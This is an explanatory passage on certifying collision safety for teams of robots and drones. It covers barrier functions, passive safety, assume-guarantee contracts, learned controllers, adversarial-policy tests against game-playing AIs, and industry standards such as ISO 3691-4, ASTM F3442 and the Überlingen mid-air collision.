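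An equal split can assign a robot more braking than it can deliver. If one robot can brake at 0.5 m/s² and the other at 1.5, they can deliver 2 m/s² together, but the weaker robot can't deliver half of that. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to robots that steer differently, such as car-like ones that can't move sideways. Its program measures how strongly each robot can accelerate away from the other and assigns the shares accordingly. In simulations with up to 30 robots, this left robots without a permitted action less often, but it didn't guarantee that they would always have one.

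Keeping each pair of robots safe doesn't guarantee that a group is safe, just as it didn't for three aircraft. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) note in *GCBF+* that a robot may have no action that satisfies the safety condition for every neighbour at once. A certifier should therefore ask what the robot does when its program finds no such action, because the proof doesn't cover that case.

### When only one robot brakes

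Suppose the second robot in the head-on example fails to brake. Starting from a gap of 1 metre, the robots collide after 0.59 seconds, even though the first robot did everything its share required. The first robot is still moving at 0.41 m/s when they collide.

The first robot needs a gap of 1.5 metres to stop before the collision, because it travels half a metre while braking and the other robot moves a metre closer in the second this takes. If the gap is 2 metres, the first robot stops and the other robot hits it half a second later.

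This second outcome is a collision, but the first robot has met a weaker standard called passive safety, under which a robot never collides while it is moving. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, prove it for a broad class of controllers. Leaving out reaction time, the gap has to be more than

v²/(2b) + V·v/b

where v is the robot's speed, b its braking rate and V the other agent's top speed. The other agent may move in any way it likes below that speed, so the proof covers every reaction.

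If the robots in a hall are all passively safe, they never collide with each other, because a collision needs at least one moving robot. Each robot's proof relies only on the others' top speed, not on their braking.

A passively safe robot may still stop right in front of another that can no longer avoid it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove passive friendly safety, which requires the robot to leave the other agent enough room to react and stop. The extra distance is V²/(2B) + τV, where B is the other agent's braking rate and τ its reaction time. The table compares the gaps for the head-on case, with τ = 0.5 seconds.

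| What the proof relies on | Gap required |
|---|---|
| Both robots brake at once | 1 m |
| Passive safety: the other robot stays below 1 m/s | 1.5 m |
| Passive friendly safety: the other robot also brakes, but may react late | 2.5 m |

Even the limit on top speed is a conduct assumption that an update can break. If engineers raise one robot's top speed from 1 to 2 m/s, its neighbours need 2.5 metres for passive safety instead of 1.5, so their proofs no longer hold even though their own software hasn't changed.

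### Contracts that depend on each other

Robots that have to work close together can't always leave these gaps. Engineers can instead give each robot a contract and prove that it keeps the contract as long as its neighbours keep theirs, a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. This looks circular, since each robot's safety depends on its neighbours' safety.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses a small example to show when circular reasoning is sound. Two processes each copy the other's output, and both outputs start at 0. Each process guarantees that its output is always 0 if the other's is, and both outputs do stay at 0. The reasoning fails if "always 0" is replaced with "eventually 1". Each process still meets its conditional guarantee, because it would copy a 1 if one ever appeared, but both outputs stay at 0 forever.

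If "always 0" fails, it fails at a particular moment, and the first process to break it does so while the other is still satisfying it. "Eventually 1" can't fail at any particular moment, so neither process is ever the first to break it.

The exact wording of a contract also matters. Suppose two robots wait at a junction, each with the contract "if the other stays out at this step, so does this one". Both could enter at the same step without breaking it, because the condition would be false for each. Abadi and Lamport's solution is to require the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption. The contract then becomes "if the other has stayed out at every step so far, this one stays out at the next".

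The proof now works by induction. Both robots start outside the junction, and if neither has entered by step t, neither enters at step t + 1. Neither robot ever enters, which prevents collisions but also means they never cross. A contract that ensures progress needs something more, such as a fixed order of crossing.

Robots move continuously, so a safety proof cannot simply advance from one time step to the next. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) shows that contracts whose guarantees hold only as long as their assumptions do are enough for a chain, such as a convoy in which each robot watches only the one ahead. When robots watch each other, these contracts are generally not enough, and a stronger form is needed.

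A good contract can allow coordinated behaviour that separate worst-case proofs would forbid. At the junction, the only danger is both robots going at once. If each may go only when that is safe whatever the other does, both wait forever. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves this with contracts such as "the second robot always waits", which lets the first one go. A program checks all the robots' contracts together and turns them into a list of permitted actions for each robot. A learning algorithm then chooses among the certified sets of contracts. The robots can keep learning without a new proof as long as they stay within their lists, but the method needs a finite model of the environment.

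*R3R* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) applies a similar idea to moving vehicles that communicate by radio. Each vehicle commits to a path that ends in something it can safely do forever, such as circling. It may switch to a new path only if that path avoids the ones its neighbours have already committed to. If it can't find one, it continues on the old path. The safety of every commitment therefore depends on earlier ones, as the induction requires.

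This works with limited radio range because every path has to stay within a radius R of its starting point. Suppose a vehicle is choosing a new path and must keep a distance δ from others. It could only come too close to a vehicle whose path started within 2R + δ, and that vehicle may since have moved by up to R, so it needs radio contact with every vehicle within 3R + δ. With a radio range of 100 metres and a δ of 1 metre, R can be up to 33 metres.

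Vielmetti and colleagues tested this in simulations with up to 128 vehicles. The proof assumes instant communication, and real radio delays could bring back the junction problem. If two vehicles replan at the same moment, each checks its new path against the other's old one, and the two new paths may cross. *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026) avoids communicating plans by giving each robot its own safe region and keeping them separate. It relies on robots detecting each other whenever their regions might overlap.

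### One robot that breaks its contract

The induction fails as soon as one robot breaks its contract. The proofs for that robot's neighbours then rest on a false assumption and guarantee nothing, even if the neighbours work perfectly. This is a serious problem for large teams. If each robot has a one in 10,000 chance of a relevant fault per day, a team of 100 will have one about every hundred days.

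A robot can cause a collision without being faulty. A robot from another manufacturer may avoid collisions among its own kind but follow a different contract. Or engineers may update a robot to brake at 0.5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s² to protect fragile goods. It then needs a metre to stop from 1 m/s, while its neighbour still needs half a metre. If both start to brake at a gap of 1 metre, as the old contract allows, they collide. Each robot could still pass a braking test on its own, because the test wouldn't check whether their stopping distances fit within the gap.

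A certifier could ask for passive safety as a fallback, but the robots would then have to keep the larger gap all the time. At a gap of 1 metre, a robot that discovers its neighbour isn't braking cannot stop in time. How far the gap can be reduced therefore depends on how much the certifier is willing to rely on the contract.

Changes to the team need their own procedure. *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for robots that join or leave a network and tests it on a platoon of miniature race cars. The protocol allows temporarily unsafe behaviour if the change requires it, and guarantees that the team will recover. A short violation may be harmless if "unsafe" means that a robot is inside a safety margin, but a guarantee of recovery is no use if it means a collision.

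### Neighbours that learned together

Engineers can also train the controllers and their barrier functions together. In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks with 8 simulated robots and then used them on up to 1,024, with low collision rates. They describe the barrier function as a "contract among agents". If every robot satisfies its barrier condition everywhere, the whole team is safe.

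The condition includes how a robot's observations change, which depends on what its neighbours do. During training, the neighbours run the same kind of controller and learn at the same time. In the head-on example at a gap of 1 metre, h stays constant if both robots brake, but falls at 1 m/s if the neighbour keeps its speed. A network trained only among robots that brake could therefore satisfy the condition in every training run but violate it the first time it encounters a robot that doesn't brake.

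Qin and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their statistical bound, which covers new data from the training distribution but not the data the controller produces in use. They therefore retrain on data from each updated controller until the process settles, as in the conformal methods. The result holds only while the team doesn't change.

Zhang and colleagues improved on this approach in *GCBF+*. They prove that one valid barrier function can cover a team of any size, which helps justify training with 8 robots and deploying over 1,000. But training checks the condition only at sampled states, so it doesn't prove that the learned function is valid.

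| Simulated environment | Success rate of the earlier version | Success rate of GCBF+ |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded, two-dimensional, with obstacles | close to 20% | over 95% |
| Complex, with nonlinear dynamics | below 10% | over 55% |

This is a large improvement, but even 95 per cent is far from what a certifier would need. Per-robot rates can also make a big team look safer than it is. If each robot has a 0.1 per cent chance of being in a collision during a run, a run with 1,024 robots will have, on average, about one robot in a collision.

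Training robots together can also hide arbitrary conventions. One team may learn to pass on the right and another on the left, and both will perform very well until their robots are mixed. This is again the problem of choosing an equilibrium, but here people may not have noticed that the robots made a choice. A simple test is to train several teams separately and exchange robots between them. Ten teams give 45 pairings, and a sharp rise in collisions would show that the original results depended on familiar partners.

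Zhang and colleagues point out that a controller also has to tell cooperative neighbours from other moving objects. If it treats everything as uncooperative, it becomes too cautious, and if it expects everything to cooperate, it hits things that don't.

### Opponents trained to cause failures

An opponent trained to make the controller fail is a much harder test than an unfamiliar partner. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained such opponents, called adversarial policies, against simulated humanoid robots that had learned to play simple physical games. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent of the time by lying on the floor in positions that made the runner's network behave erratically. The runner often fell over without being touched.

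Go programs had similar weaknesses. In 2023, Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, in more than 97 per cent of games. Even amateurs could beat their adversary, but it led KataGo into positions with cyclic groups of stones, which KataGo misjudged. Millions of games of self-play had not corrected the error, probably because KataGo, as its own opponent, rarely created such positions.

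In a study presented in 2025, Tom Tseng and colleagues tried to defend against the attack by training on hand-made examples of it, training repeatedly against new adversaries, and using a different network architecture. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an adversary trained specifically against the defended program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one.

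The results matter for certification even though nobody in a warehouse is likely to train a robot to confuse another one. They show that a controller can do extremely well against its usual partners and still fail against simple behaviour that it hasn't met. Testers can also use adversarial training to produce a hostile opponent when they can't design one by hand, which was the difficulty in the drone tests of Safe-visor. However, passing a test against any simulated opponent, including a trained one, is no substitute for a worst-case proof or a supervisor.

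### What a certifier can demand

In a closed fleet, one operator controls every robot and can give the certifier all the programs. *Verse* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a software library for analysing such programs together. In one example, two drones fly on three vertically stacked tracks, and each switches tracks if the other gets too close. The library explored the combinations of decisions and found one in which a drone moves down to avoid the other and may collide with it, even though the rule looks sensible for either drone alone. The analysis covers a limited time and currently estimates the drones' motion statistically. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of robots.

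For larger closed fleets, a certifier can require a common contract, a supervisor on each robot that enforces it, and a list of software versions that may operate together. An update to one robot should trigger a check of every contract that relies on it. Some existing practice fits this approach. VDA 5050, a German interface standard for driverless transport vehicles, lets a central program release a route in sections. A vehicle may drive only on the released part, so the program can keep two vehicles from using the same section at once.

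A mixed fleet contains robots from several manufacturers and often human-driven forklifts, so no robot's safety should depend on an unfamiliar neighbour following its contract. A certifier can demand passive safety against anything that moves below the site's speed limit, and allow cooperation only to improve traffic flow. Robots then need more space, and Kim and colleagues warn that treating neighbours as worst-case obstacles can lead to deadlock in dense traffic. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions*, suggest a compromise in which team members share the work of staying safe but treat outsiders as uncontrollable, though they have tested it only in simulation.

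The main standards for mobile robots rely more on stopping than on cooperation. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires a truck to detect people in its path and stop. The American R15.08 series covers industrial mobile robots, and its second part, from 2023, deals with installing them at a particular site. Stopping for people is close to passive safety and, like it, doesn't require the truck to predict how a person will react. A site assessment is also a good place to record the top speed and braking rate that each robot's proof assumes of the others.

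Shared airspace is harder because many aircraft can't stop. Drones that fly beyond their pilot's sight need a detect-and-avoid system. The usual measure of its safety is the risk ratio, which is the number of near mid-air collisions with the system divided by the number without it, over a large set of simulated encounters. ASTM F3442, a standard for small drones, requires a ratio of at most 0.18 if the other aircraft broadcasts its position and 0.30 if it doesn't.

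The result depends on how the other aircraft, the intruder, behaves in the simulation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built widely used encounter models from radar recordings. In the model for aircraft that air traffic control isn't separating, the two flight paths are statistically independent, so the intruder doesn't respond to the drone. Testers can add a response by giving the intruder a collision avoidance system and a simulated pilot, who typically starts to follow the system's advice after five seconds.

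It is reasonable to assume that an intruder won't respond if its pilot never sees the drone, which is common because small drones are hard to see. But this assumption can hide a risk. Suppose 1,000 encounters would end in a near collision without the system. The system prevents 850 of them and causes 30 new ones, which gives a ratio of exactly 0.18. If the intruder's pilot spots the drone in one in twenty of the 850 prevented cases and turns into the drone's new path, there are about 42 more near collisions. The ratio rises to 0.22, and the system fails.

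Collision avoidance systems on airliners deal with this by exchanging messages, so that one advises its pilots to climb and the other to descend. This contract failed over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002. The system on a Tupolev advised its crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The crew of a Boeing cargo plane also descended, following their own system's advice. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now require pilots to follow the system if its advice conflicts with the controller's.

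Drone certifiers should therefore ask for separate risk ratios for intruders that ignore the drone, those that follow coordinated advice and those that turn the wrong way. An average over all three would depend on how common each behavior is, which may change as pilots get used to flying near drones.
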